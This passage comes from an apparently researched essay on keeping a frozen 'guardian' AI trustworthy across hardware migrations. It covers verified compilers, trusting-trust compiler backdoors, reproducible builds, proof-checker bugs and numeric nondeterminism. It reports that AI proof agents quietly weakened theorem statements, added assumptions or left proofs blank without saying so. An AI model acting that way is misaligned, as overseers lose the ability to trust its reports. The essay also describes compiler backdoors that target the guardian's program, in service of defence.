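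Agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most of the proofs for later. Other agents then compared the translation with the original. Their first audit found 1,091 statements that the translators had reduced to "True". Any proof assistant will accept such a theorem because it is trivial to prove, but it guarantees nothing. The audit also found that the command meant to build the whole project had left out all the translated files, so earlier successful builds had tested almost nothing.

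After eleven broad rounds of review and repair, the team finalized the statements and the agents began the proofs. They had 4,908 obligations, each a theorem to prove or a certificate to supply. The agents had completed all but 471 when the expert stopped the automatic stage, and they finished the rest in sessions he guided. Of his 1,071 messages during the project, three gave technical direction. The others mostly assigned work, scheduled reviews or asked questions.

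The proof stage exposed two more errors that the reviews had missed. In one, converting the number 1.0 to a longer format and then to an integer gave 0. Agents trying to prove that the conversion worked proved instead that it didn't. Proofs can help find wrong definitions, but only if somebody has stated a theorem that the wrong definition violates.

The finished Lean compiler has a theorem of the same form as CompCert's, and its proof uses no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. But no theorem connects the Lean version to the Rocq version. If the Lean description of C differs from the original, the new theorem may be true but guarantee something different from CompCert's. The evidence that the two versions agree comes from audits and differential tests, in which the team ran both on the same inputs and compared the results.

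In tests, the team compared the intermediate code for 18,807 programs at nine stages of optimised compilation and found no difference. They also ran 202 functions from the formal definitions on 37.4 million inputs and got bit-identical results. To check that the comparison could detect errors, they deliberately put faults into most of the passes, and it caught every one on at least some programs.

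Even so, Wang and colleagues list important gaps. The tests run the compiler, but they don't run the full formal descriptions of C and assembly code that the theorem depends on. If a translated rule wrongly classed some ordinary programs as undefined, the theorem would no longer cover them, and no test result would change. Only the audits could find this error, and they were incomplete. In the last review of the obligations, 25 of the project's 166 parts lacked an accepted result, and the expert waived the final checks after a limited repair.

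That was reasonable for a research project, but a guardian's keepers should not accept it, because an error in a definition would carry into every later proof. As with emulators, they should also check each new translation against the original rather than the previous one. Shorter definitions would make this easier. Axon's description of its source language takes about 200 lines, which many people could check independently. A guardian's makers might do well to write its program in a language that small instead of C.

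The keepers might also keep the same proof system for a long time. Checking a proof isn't urgent, so they could run the old proof assistant on a slow emulator and write the proofs for each new chip in the proof assistant's language. The definitions of the source language would then never need translation. The emulator would become part of the trusted base, and somebody would still have to know how to write proofs in a language that nobody else used.

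### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, the cost of proofs would have made such plans look extravagant. The essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the effort behind the first two projects in this table:

| Project | Who wrote the proofs | Size in lines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, first version | people | 42,000 | about 3 person-years |
| seL4 kernel | people | 200,000 | about 20 person-years |
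| CertiCoq, first transformation | people | 5,294 | several months |
| CertiCoq, second transformation | AI agent | 7,783 | about 96 hours |
| Axon | AI agent | 38,188 | 34 days |
| CompCert4Lean | AI agents | 391,963 | about six weeks |

The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are, because Axon's language is much simpler than C and the agents in the other two projects had human proofs to follow. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) gave an agent the human proof for one transformation in CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Rocq's own programming language, and asked it to adapt the method to a related transformation. She had tried the second proof herself and set it aside as too complex. The saving is still very large, and agents can do more than adapt existing proofs. In 24 hours of work on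 CompCert4Lean, the model GPT-6 Astra added three optimisations with new proofs and no further human help. Test programs then ran 11.7 per cent faster than with the original CompCert.

At these prices, the keepers could afford a new proof for every chip. They could also have separate teams prove the same compiler correct in two proof assistants, so that a bug in one checker would be less likely to hide an error in the compiler. And they could verify parts such as assemblers and linkers, which developers have usually left unproved because the work was too tedious.

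Even when agents make proofs easy to produce, people still need to check what the agents have proved. When the CertiCoq agent could not prove part of a theorem about programs that never finish, it weakened the statement without reporting the change and proved the weaker version. Paraskevopoulou discovered this only when proving the final theorem. Rinard describes similar behaviour in Axon's agent, which sometimes added assumptions to a theorem or left part of a proof blank when the proof became difficult.

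The published CertiCoq theorem covers only programs that finish. A guardian's main program is supposed to run indefinitely, so such a theorem would not apply to it. Keepers who read only the words "verified compiler" would not have known about this restriction. Paraskevopoulou's later work with AI models extended the proof to programs that never finish.

Somebody therefore has to check whether the theorem statements and the descriptions of the language and the chip are right. AI agents can also help with this, as they did in the CompCert4Lean audits, which used about 59 per cent of the project's recorded computation. But no proof checker can confirm that a formal description matches a real chip. That requires tests on the chip and information from its manufacturer, and making proofs easier to produce does not make manufacturers more willing to share that information.

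### The program and the weights

The verified compilers described here all produce code for ordinary processors. Today's AI models mostly run on specialised chips, whose compilers and libraries have not been verified, and in 2025 a fault in one of those compilers affected answers from Claude. Keepers could run a guardian's network on ordinary processors, which would be considerably slower, or extend the proofs to the specialised chips, whose makers would have to disclose much more about how the chips calculate.

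If the keepers manage this, the theorem guarantees that the new machine code carries out the guardian's inference program as written, including any faults. If the program has always cut off the last word of very long reports, the ported program will do the same. This is the right result for preservation, because the agent that the makers tested and approved had the fault too. To correct it, the keepers would have to change the source, and that would change the agent.

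The weights are data that the inference program reads, so the theorem holds for any weights, just as the simulation proof in the small example holds for any sensor reading. That includes random numbers and the weights of an agent that meant to harm people. Proving that particular weights produce good behaviour would require a definition of good behaviour as precise as the one CompCert's developers wrote for C, and nobody knows how to write one. A verified port can preserve whatever the makers put into the weights, but evidence that it was worth preserving has to come from elsewhere.

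## Making sure the build tools are honest

A proof about a compiler covers its source code, but the keepers will run its machine code, which an earlier compiler produced. If somebody tampered with that earlier compiler, the machine code can be wrong even if the proof is correct.

### A change that disappears from the source

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described this problem in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), beginning with a harmless case. Suppose programmers want to write \v for a vertical tab, a control character with the code number 11. They put the number 11 in the compiler's source and compile it. The new compiler translates \v into 11, so they can replace the 11 in its source with \v. The number is then nowhere in the source, but every later compiler still translates \v correctly because it gets the number from the compiler that built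 it.

Thompson used the same trick for a malicious change. His altered compiler recognised when it was compiling the program that checks passwords and added a secret password that always worked. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes into the new compiler. He could then delete both from the source, because compiling the clean source with the altered compiler still produced an altered compiler.

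An attacker could use this method to make a compiler recognise the guardian's inference program and alter how that program handles one kind of report. A long chain of builds makes this more serious because each new compiler inherits the change from the one that built it. Suppose there are 500 rebuilds, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody slips in such a change. If nothing removes these changes, the last compiler has about a 39 per cent chance of carrying at least one.

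Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, points out that a compiler with a hidden malicious change has to recognise the programs it targets, and may fail to once programmers have rewritten them. An attacker can compensate by giving the compiler many patterns to match. A frozen guardian makes the attack easier because its source code never changes, so a pattern that matches it once will always match. If the keepers also freeze the compiler, the pattern that recognises the compiler's own source code will keep working too.

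### Rebuilding and comparing

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Independent groups can then each build the guardian's program and compare hashes. If one group's build machine has been tampered with, its hash will differ from the others'.

Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons. The compiler may write the date into the file, or the result may depend on the time zone or the version of the operating system. Developers fix these problems one at a time, for example by giving every build the same artificial date.

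Debian, a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of packages, now requires reproducibility. In May 2026, the Debian Release Team announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that it was blocking new packages that nobody could reproduce and existing ones that had stopped being reproducible. The Reproducible Builds project (2026) notes that Debian may grant some exceptions.

Two tests measure Debian's progress towards reproducible builds. The first compiles each package for the next release twice, under different conditions. According to the Reproducible Builds dashboard, 95.4 per cent of packages come out identical and 3.3 per cent do not. The second tries to recreate the files that Debian distributes from a record of the original build. Borisov gives a success rate of over 98 per cent for this test in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. Only the second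 test can reveal that someone has compromised Debian's own build machines.

The kind of software AI systems use is much further behind. According to Reproducible Builds, Jens Dietrich, Spencer Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases of Python packages. Two automatic rebuilding tools matched the published files exactly in only 15.4 and 19.1 per cent of their rebuilds. Using a program that ignores harmless differences, the researchers showed that many of the other rebuilds were equivalent to the published files, but the keepers would then have to trust that program too.

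Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps from between 2018 and 2026 that had all been reproducible when released. They rebuilt 83 per cent, and 94 per cent of those were still bit-identical, so about 78 per cent of the original set were still reproducible. In three-quarters of the failures, something the build needed was missing. Losing a fifth of its reproducible builds in under eight years would be disastrous for a guardian, though its keepers could avoid most of these losses by storing everything the builds use.

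Reproducible builds don't catch Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same altered compiler, because all the groups get the same corrupted file and their hashes match.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, brings in a second compiler with a different origin. Call the compiler under suspicion K and the second one T. In the simplest case, K's makers built it by compiling its source with K itself, and the check goes like this:

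1. Compile K's source with K, and confirm that the result is identical to K. This shows that the keepers have the right source and settings, although an altered compiler would pass too.
2. Compile K's source with T. Call the result K1.
3. Compile K's source again, this time with K1. Call the result K2.
4. Compare K2 with K, bit by bit.

K1's machine code will differ from K's, because T and K choose different machine instructions. But if K1 and K are both correct translations of the same source, they do the same thing, so they should produce identical files when they compile the same program. If K contains a hidden change, K1 should lack it, because K had no part in making K1. K2 will then lack it too, and will differ from K. If K's makers built it with some other compiler, step 2 uses that compiler's source instead.

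Wheeler proved that, under certain conditions, a match shows K's machine code corresponds to its source. T must handle every language feature the source uses, in the way the source requires. T, the machines and the comparison program must contain nothing that would corrupt the check. T may be slow, or even malicious in ways that don't affect the check. A match doesn't show that the source is harmless, so people still have to read it.

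A second proof shows that if the compilers are honest and K's source always gives the same output from the same input, K2 will equal K. A mismatch therefore means that at least one of these assumptions is false, though not necessarily because of an attack. Wheeler tried the method on a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, on GCC, and on a small C compiler called tcc, where he ran into an ordinary defect in the handling of 8-bit numbers. The keepers would have to trace every mismatch to its cause before using the compiler.

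Two unrelated compilers are unlikely to contain Thompson's attack by accident, even though Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often fail together. Wheeler argues that those programs shared ordinary mistakes, whereas the attack needs a clever change that copies itself. The compilers also have to agree on only one input, K's source, while Knight and Leveson tested a million. An attacker who could reach both compilers might still plant the change in each, so the keepers should repeat the check with several versions of T, since one uncompromised T is enough to expose the change.

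Dropping K and building everything with T would make T the target of attack and leave nothing to check it against. An old compiler is a particularly good choice for T, because its author could not have known what the guardian's program would look like. But T must be able to compile K's source, so K's developers should avoid newer language features.

### Starting from 357 bytes

A more thorough approach is to avoid relying on any existing compiler. A bootstrappable system starts from a program so small that people can check every byte, and builds everything else from source. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes the best-developed example, in which more than 22,000 packages of a free operating system are built up from a single 357-byte program.

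The program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, skips comments, and writes each pair as a byte. For example, the digits 58 become the byte for the x86 instruction that takes a number off the stack. Hex0's own source is a text file of such pairs, with a comment explaining each instruction. A person who strips out the comments and converts the digits gets hex0 itself, so Guix counts the 357 bytes as source code. They come to 714 digits, which would fit on a printed page.

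The chain from there to a modern compiler runs roughly as follows:

- Hex0 builds a slightly more capable program of the same kind, hex1, and a few more steps lead to simple assemblers.
- These build M2-Planet, a compiler for a small part of the C language.
- M2-Planet compiles Mes, about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes runs programs in the language Scheme, and one of those programs is a fuller C compiler.
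- That compiler builds a version of tcc, which can compile itself.
- With tcc, the chain reaches an old version of GCC (2.95.3), then a later one (4.9.4), and from there the rest of the system.

When Guix announced this, the chain had a large gap because the program that directed the first builds was a ready-made file of about 25 megabytes, more than 70,000 times the size of the seed. The chain also worked only on x86 processors. The old GCC couldn't support RISC-V, a newer processor family, because it predates those chips. The first official GCC with RISC-V support was written in C++, so building it required an existing C++ compiler. Volunteers had to add RISC-V support to an older GCC.

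Guix also found that GNU developers had known how to do much of this in the early 1990s, but the practice had since been forgotten. New dependencies had also made it harder. For example, a basic C library that almost every program uses has needed Python to build since 2018. As with archived models, a guardian's keepers would have to run their chain from time to time to know that it still works.

Another possible starting point is a standard Unix command shell. Reproducible Builds reports that Laurent Huberdeau's C compiler, pnut, can build itself and tcc from readable source on any such shell. The keepers could start one chain from hex0 and another from a shell, then check one against the other by diverse double-compiling.

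### Small proof checkers

If the keepers have a proof that the guardian's own machine code matches its source, they need to trust only the formal statement of what was proved and the program that checks the proof. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel, have such a proof for some processors. A proof checker is much smaller than a compiler, so several teams can each write one.

Events in 2026 showed both the value and the limits of having several proof checkers. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's official checker wrongly accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the two checkers accepted it because of unrelated bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one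 because its author had copied that part of the official checker's design.

Unrelated bugs in two checkers rarely affect the same proof by chance, but someone who knows of both can write a proof that exploits both. Independent checkers therefore protect less against an attacker than against accidents. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, though he had not seen one exploit them without being asked to. A public comparison of Lean checkers now includes 36, which makes it much harder to fool all of them.

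Breitner contributed con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. The compiler that builds it could still introduce a fault. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the remedy, a second version called con-ron, written in Rust and proved to follow the same method. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to appear in Rust's as well. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a real case in which Lean marked a bogus proof as correct because of a fault in a function for splitting text, even though the proof checker itself had no error.

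The checks on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November combined several of these defences. Dozens of people compiled its 17 million lines and got the same exported file, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Checkers written in several programming languages then accepted that file. The file contained only the proof, so any malicious code in the original source could not run during these checks. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem was the intended one. A guardian's keepers could check a proof about its machine code in the same way.

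### The chips that run the checks

All of these checks run on processors, and someone can hide a change in a processor too. Thompson warned that tampering gets harder to find at lower levels, and that a well-placed change in microcode, the built-in instructions that control a processor, would be almost impossible to detect. Wheeler's proof also requires the keepers to trust the hardware. Engineers design chips, and factories make them, using software that runs on earlier chips. The keepers can't check a chip by rebuilding it from its design and comparing hashes.

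They can run the same build on very different machines and compare the results, because a correct build gives the same file on all of them. The machines could include chips from rival manufacturers, chips older than the guardian's program, and emulators running on both. To go unnoticed, an attacker would have to corrupt all of them in the same way. This is a strong defence but not a proof, and different brands of chip may share a factory or design software. Only the first step avoids the problem, because it is 357 bytes long and a person can check it by hand.

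### What to archive

A later builder should be able to repeat the whole chain without trusting the previous one. For that, the archive needs at least:

- **The seed**, printed as well as stored, with its comments and a full description of the processor it runs on.
- **The source of every program in the chain**, including old versions that serve only as stepping stones. Nothing should come from a network during the build. One user could not reproduce a common search program, grep, because its build fetched translations from a remote site.
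- **Exact instructions and settings**, including the artificial date, and the hash of every intermediate file.
- **At least two unrelated compilers**, as source and as machine code, that can each compile the main compiler.
- **The proofs, in a plain exported form**, with several checkers and a description of the format from which somebody could write a new one.
- **A log of past mismatches** and what caused them.

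*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) is a good model for archiving the proofs. The page provides the exported proof, 61.6 gigabytes unpacked, with hashes, logs, version numbers and the commands for repeating the checks. It also shows how quickly tools become incompatible. Three of the checkers supplied with a newer version of Lean could not process the proof. Two did not support one of its constructions, and the third could not read the core library of a version three releases older. The keepers should therefore archive the exact checkers that worked.

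At each migration, two teams could separately write an emulator for the seed's processor and run the chain on it. The emulators can be slow. Each team can check its intermediate files against the archived hashes until it reaches a compiler that produces code for the new chip. The archive has no hashes for that last stage because the chip did not exist when the makers created the archive, so the teams have to compare their results with each other. Both teams also have to read the new part of the compiler's source.

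## Why the same weights give different outputs on different machines

The guardian might answer differently on a new chip even if its weights are intact, its program was built without tampering and the chip has no faults. Different chips add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so their results differ in the last digits. In a language model, that can be enough to change a word, and every later word depends on the ones before it.

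### Rounding and the order of addition

Most neural networks calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets their size, like 1.25 × 10³ in scientific notation. This format can represent both very large and very small values in a few bits, but the computer has to round most results. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230 and 23.4, an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The exact sum is 1,253.4, but the machine can store only 1,250.

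The size of the error depends on the order of the additions. If the same machine adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010. Thinking Machines, an AI company, repeatedly shuffled and added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, and got 102 different totals.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied two short lists of numbers on two Nvidia chips and added the four products, which were 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. The exact answer is 0.002. The A100 returned 0.0020 and the L40S returned 0. Both small numbers are kept if the two large ones cancel first, but a small number added to a large one is lost because it is too small to change the stored digits. Strict left-to-right addition in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would give 0.001, because only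 the first small number would be lost.

The paper does not explain why these two chips differed. Its later tests found the same internal structure in both chip families, so the cause may have been the software that chose the instructions. But those tests also found differences in hardware. Nvidia's chips multiply small blocks of numbers in special circuits called tensor cores. The A100's tensor cores add the first eight products to the running total and then add the next eight. The newer H100's tensor cores add all sixteen at once and keep one more bit during the addition. Nvidia does not document this behaviour, so the team worked it out by experiment.

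### From a last digit to a different answer

A language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. If the keepers have switched off random sampling, the program always picks the most likely token. Usually one token is much more likely than the others, so rounding doesn't change the choice. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small rounding error can make the program pick the other one.

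*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) records a case in which a model's most likely next token differed between two hardware setups. On one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On the other, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the two runs had different inputs from that point on.

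The tests covered four models of seven or eight billion weights on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU (graphics processor), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The table gives the results for one of the reasoning models on a mathematics exam, in three common number formats. Formats with more bits for their digits require less rounding.

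| Format | Bits for the digits | Standard deviation of accuracy across setups | Average standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits in all) | 7 | 9.15 percentage points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 (16 bits in all) | 10 | 5.74 percentage points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 (32 bits in all) | 23 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's summary describes the figures for BF16, a widely used format, as differences of up to 9 per cent and 9,000 tokens. These are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst setups must have been larger, at least 17 percentage points in accuracy. But the exam has only 30 questions, so each changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point. The two models that answer without long reasoning varied by less than two points on the exam. In a long chain of reasoning,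 rounding has more chances to change a token, and each change can affect more of the text that follows.

Cooper and colleagues, who built ReproFuse, worked out how often tokens should change. They measured the margin between the two most likely tokens, defined as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, at 2.6 million positions. The median margin was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, so at a typical position the first token was at least 55 times as likely as the second. But about 1 per cent of positions had a margin below 0.1. In this range, the share of positions with a margin smaller than x is roughly 0.1 × x, though this varies somewhat between models.

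Moving to another chip shifts the margin by some amount d. The token changes if d is larger than the margin and acts in the right direction, which it does half the time. The chance of a change at each token is therefore about

p = ½ × 0.1 × d.

With BF16, the median shift between chips was 0.063, which makes p, the chance that a given token changes, about 1 in 320. The chance that a 1,000-token answer changes somewhere is then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 96 per cent. When the team used 32-bit arithmetic, the median shift between two of the chips fell to 0.000018. That lowers p to about 1 in 1.1 million, and the chance that the answer changes to about 0.1 per cent.

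The full calculation uses all the measured shifts instead of the median, and its median prediction was 1.5 times the observed rate. In the BF16 tests, the answer text differed between at least one pair of chips for 31 to 100 per cent of problems.

The formula implies that making the rounding errors ten times smaller makes changed tokens ten times rarer, but no number of digits eliminates them. If an agent wrote a million tokens a day in 32-bit arithmetic, then about once a day it would still choose a different token on a new chip than it would have on the old one.

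### How other requests change the answer

The same weights can give different outputs even on a single machine. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights, which always chose the most likely next token. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

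When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical. People often attribute differing outputs to a GPU's many small processors, or cores, finishing in an unpredictable order and adding their results as they arrive, but the programs that run a finished language model normally don't add numbers that way.

The cause was batching, in which a server saves time by processing several users' requests together. The size of each batch depends on how many people are using the server. When the batch is large, each core can add up one request's numbers from beginning to end, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program divides each long sum among several cores and combines their totals. This changes how the numbers are grouped, and therefore how the results are rounded. This can also happen on other kinds of processor.

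If a guardian watched many laboratories, its judgement of one report could also depend on how many others arrived at the same moment. Copies of the guardian at busy and quiet sites might disagree even though nothing was broken, and a voter comparing their outputs would treat the difference as a fault.

The remedy is to make the kernels batch-invariant. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. A batch-invariant kernel groups the numbers the same way whatever the batch size. Attention, in which the network uses the earlier text, is the hardest operation to make batch-invariant. A program normally divides 1,000 earlier tokens evenly among however many cores are free. The batch-invariant version always cuts them into pieces of 256, with a last piece of 232, and adds up their results in the same order.

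With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. A test job of 1,000 short answers from a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the company had not put much work into speed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, made its whole training system batch-invariant, so the technique works at the scale of a leading model. In most situations their matrix multiplication was at least as fast as the standard method.

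### Repeatable on one machine, identical on all

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. A calculation is repeatable if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bit-identical across machines if different kinds of hardware produce exactly the same bits. Batch-invariant kernels make a calculation repeatable but not bit-identical across machines, because another type of GPU may still add the numbers in a different order.

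A guardian's keepers would always want repeatability, so that identical machines can check one another. They would also need bit-identity when they replace those machines with a different kind.

PyTorch, the most widely used software for neural networks, has a deterministic mode, but according to Yang and colleagues it guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform. They add that some GPU programs leave the last stage of translation into machine code to the driver, the software that controls the chip, so a driver update can change the arithmetic even when the program stays the same. The keepers would have to freeze the drivers and libraries along with the agent, and test every security update as if it were a migration.

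### The Claude faults of 2025

Companies that run one model on several kinds of chip usually aim for equally good answers, not bit-for-bit identical ones. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and says it holds them to "strict equivalence standards". InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* describes the bugs behind the poor answers that users began to complain about in August and early September 2025.

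One fault was a latent bug in the compiler for Google's TPUs. It made the compiler mistranslate a fast routine for finding the most likely tokens, which affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Two other faults overlapped with it. A wrong setting on some TPU servers corrupted the output of three other models, in one case for more than a week. A routing error sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

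The compiler bug was an error, unlike the normal disagreement between correct chips, but that disagreement makes such errors harder to find. If healthy chips already give different texts for most long answers, a different text is not evidence of a fault, and engineers have to look for a decline in average quality. Anthropic responded in part by running more sensitive quality tests in more places. If its three platforms had produced bit-identical outputs, one mismatched answer would have shown that something was wrong. Bit-identical outputs matter more for a guardian than for a chatbot, because a guardian may not have many users to notice when its answers get worse.

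### Keeping more digits

The simplest way to reduce differences between chips' outputs is to calculate in 32-bit numbers. According to Yuan and colleagues, this takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. They therefore designed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each set to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast uses 34 per cent less memory than full 32-bit calculation. With it, fewer than 3.4 per cent of a reasoning model's answers to the 500-problem test differed between setups, compared with more than 90 per cent in BF16.

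LayerCast makes the errors smaller but does not fix the order in which each chip adds numbers. Cooper and colleagues used it to run seven matrix products on an A100, an L40S and an H100, and none was bit-identical on all three. The final answers differed in at most 0.51 per cent of problems. That would satisfy most users, but agreement at each token is a matter of luck, and a guardian would write a great many tokens.

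### Fixing the order of operations

ReproFuse goes further by making every GPU do the same additions in the same order. It does this by dividing up each sum based only on the size of the matrices. It also avoids the tensor cores, whose arithmetic is undocumented, and instead uses ordinary 32-bit instructions, for which a public standard defines every bit of the result.

The designers had to give up a common way of gaining speed, in which software times several versions of a kernel on the chip it is running on and keeps the fastest. When the team tried this on the three GPUs, the search chose the same version on all of them for only three of nine matrix sizes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for one of the nine sizes, so an agent that tuned itself this way could change its arithmetic simply by restarting.

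With ReproFuse, all seven matrix products were bit-identical on the three GPUs. The team then ran three models on four sets of problems. In 11 of the 12 combinations, every answer was the same on all three GPUs. In the other, one token out of 381,426 differed, because two tokens had exactly tied scores on the H100 and very slightly different scores on the other GPUs. The team traced this to the attention calculation, which ReproFuse doesn't control. The H100 does that calculation in a different order, so most of the gaps between its top tokens' scores still differed from the other GPUs' in the last digits, usually by too little to change the output.

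ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, mostly because it reads the weights from memory in 16-bit form. The models had three to eight billion weights, and all the chips came from Nvidia.

Gensyn, a company that builds tools for verifying AI calculations, has a library called RepOps that covers every operation in a network, including attention. Its results are bit-identical on Nvidia and Apple GPUs and on the two main families of ordinary processor, x86 and ARM. Donaghy and colleagues describe what this required besides a fixed order of addition:

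- Compilers use the combined multiply-and-add instruction, which rounds only once, as they see fit. RepOps avoids it and always rounds twice.
- Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while other processors keep them. RepOps replaces them everywhere.
- Different chips produce different random numbers from the same starting value. RepOps calculates each random number from the starting value and its position in the sequence, so the way a chip divides up the work has no effect.

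Their general rule is to copy the least capable machine in the set. That works for existing machines, but a guardian's makers can't know what the least capable machine of the next thousand years will lack. If a future chip has no suitable instruction for some step, the keepers will have to imitate the instruction in software, which gives the right bits but is slower.

Gensyn used RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 48 H100s for about 28 days. Anyone can replay any of its 80,957 training steps on a single ordinary machine and check the result against a published hash. If a guardian were trained this way, later generations could test whether its weights came from the training its makers described.

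Training with RepOps was 5.2 times slower than with standard PyTorch on the full set of machines, and 6.8 times slower on a single server with eight GPUs. Both figures are for doing most of the multiplication in 8-bit whole numbers, which saved time. With 16-bit floating-point numbers, the single server was 12.2 times slower. Partly because of this slowdown, the developers trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as a comparable model, and it scored lower on most tests. They also describe RepOps as proprietary, and a guardian should not depend on a library whose source code its keepers do not have.

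ReproFuse and RepOps would give different results, because ReproFuse uses the instruction that rounds once and RepOps avoids it. Each system's results are reproducible only under its own rules. A guardian's makers would have to choose one set of rules before they test and approve the agent, and archive those rules as part of its program.

### Calculating with whole numbers

Using whole numbers avoids this problem. Adding them involves no rounding as long as the total fits in the space the program gives it, so the order makes no difference. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes software called tritify that runs existing models this way. It converts each weight to a whole number of about 19 bits, with a scale factor shared by many weights. It looks up the values of functions such as exponentials in a table. When it has to shorten a number,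 it follows the same rule on every machine.

A model with half a billion weights gave the same output hash on an Apple ARM chip and an AMD x86 chip. Using the processor's parallel instructions and many threads cut the time for one test from 133.7 seconds to 11.4 without changing any bit of the output. Karim also ran GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106.9 billion weights, across three machines, none of which had enough memory for the whole converted model. Asked for the capital of France, the model took 634 seconds to reply "The capital of France is Paris." The intermediate results at each of the network's 46 layers matched those from a single machine, which had to fetch parts of the model from disk as it ran.

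Converting the agent to whole numbers changes it slightly. In a test text, the small model's most likely token stayed the same at 509 of 512 positions, and the other three were near ties. This change would matter for an existing agent. But if the makers converted the guardian before testing and approving it, the whole-number version would be the original.

The software sets some scale factors from the largest value in each group of data it processes. Grouping the input differently can therefore change the result, so every machine has to follow the same schedule. The software is also slower than normal calculation, and Karim has compared a GPU with an ordinary processor only for one matrix product, not for a whole model.

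Bit-identical outputs don't prove that a model is running correctly, as a mistake during the project showed. One model's settings file left out a small constant, and an early version of the software used 0.000001 where the original program used 0.00001. This model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and with the wrong constant it selected the same ones as the original only 45.5 per cent of the time. With the right constant, the two agreed in 508 of 512 cases. Before Karim corrected the mistake, he had run the model across six machines in three places, and their combined output had matched a single machine's exactly because every machine used the same wrong constant. Redundant computers that share a design fault can agree in the same way. The keepers would therefore also need outputs from the original agent for comparison, and an archive that includes every constant.

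### Imitating the original chip

Fixed rules suit an agent whose makers adopt them at the start. If the guardian had already run for years on undocumented hardware, its keepers would need to reproduce that hardware's arithmetic. Two groups have shown how to work out what that arithmetic is.

Yang and colleagues work out the order in which a chip adds numbers by giving it test sums. Each sum is a long list of zeros except for three entries: 1,024, −1,024 and a very small number. If the chip adds the small number while the running total is 1,024, the small number is lost to rounding. It survives if the two large numbers have already cancelled or are in a separate part of the sum. By moving the large pair along the list and checking when the small number survives, they can find where the chip divides the sum. In one case, the chip divided a list of 576 products into three parts of 192.

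Badash and colleagues used similar tests to determine the order, precision and rounding of Nvidia's tensor cores, then wrote a program that imitates these circuits on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the chips' on all of 100,000 random products of small matrices. The program took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns on an Apple desktop processor. At that rate, a network that uses a trillion weights per token would take about 12 minutes to produce each token. That is much faster than the 19 hours estimated for the Universal Virtual Computer, and fast enough to check occasional answers, but too slow to run a guardian.

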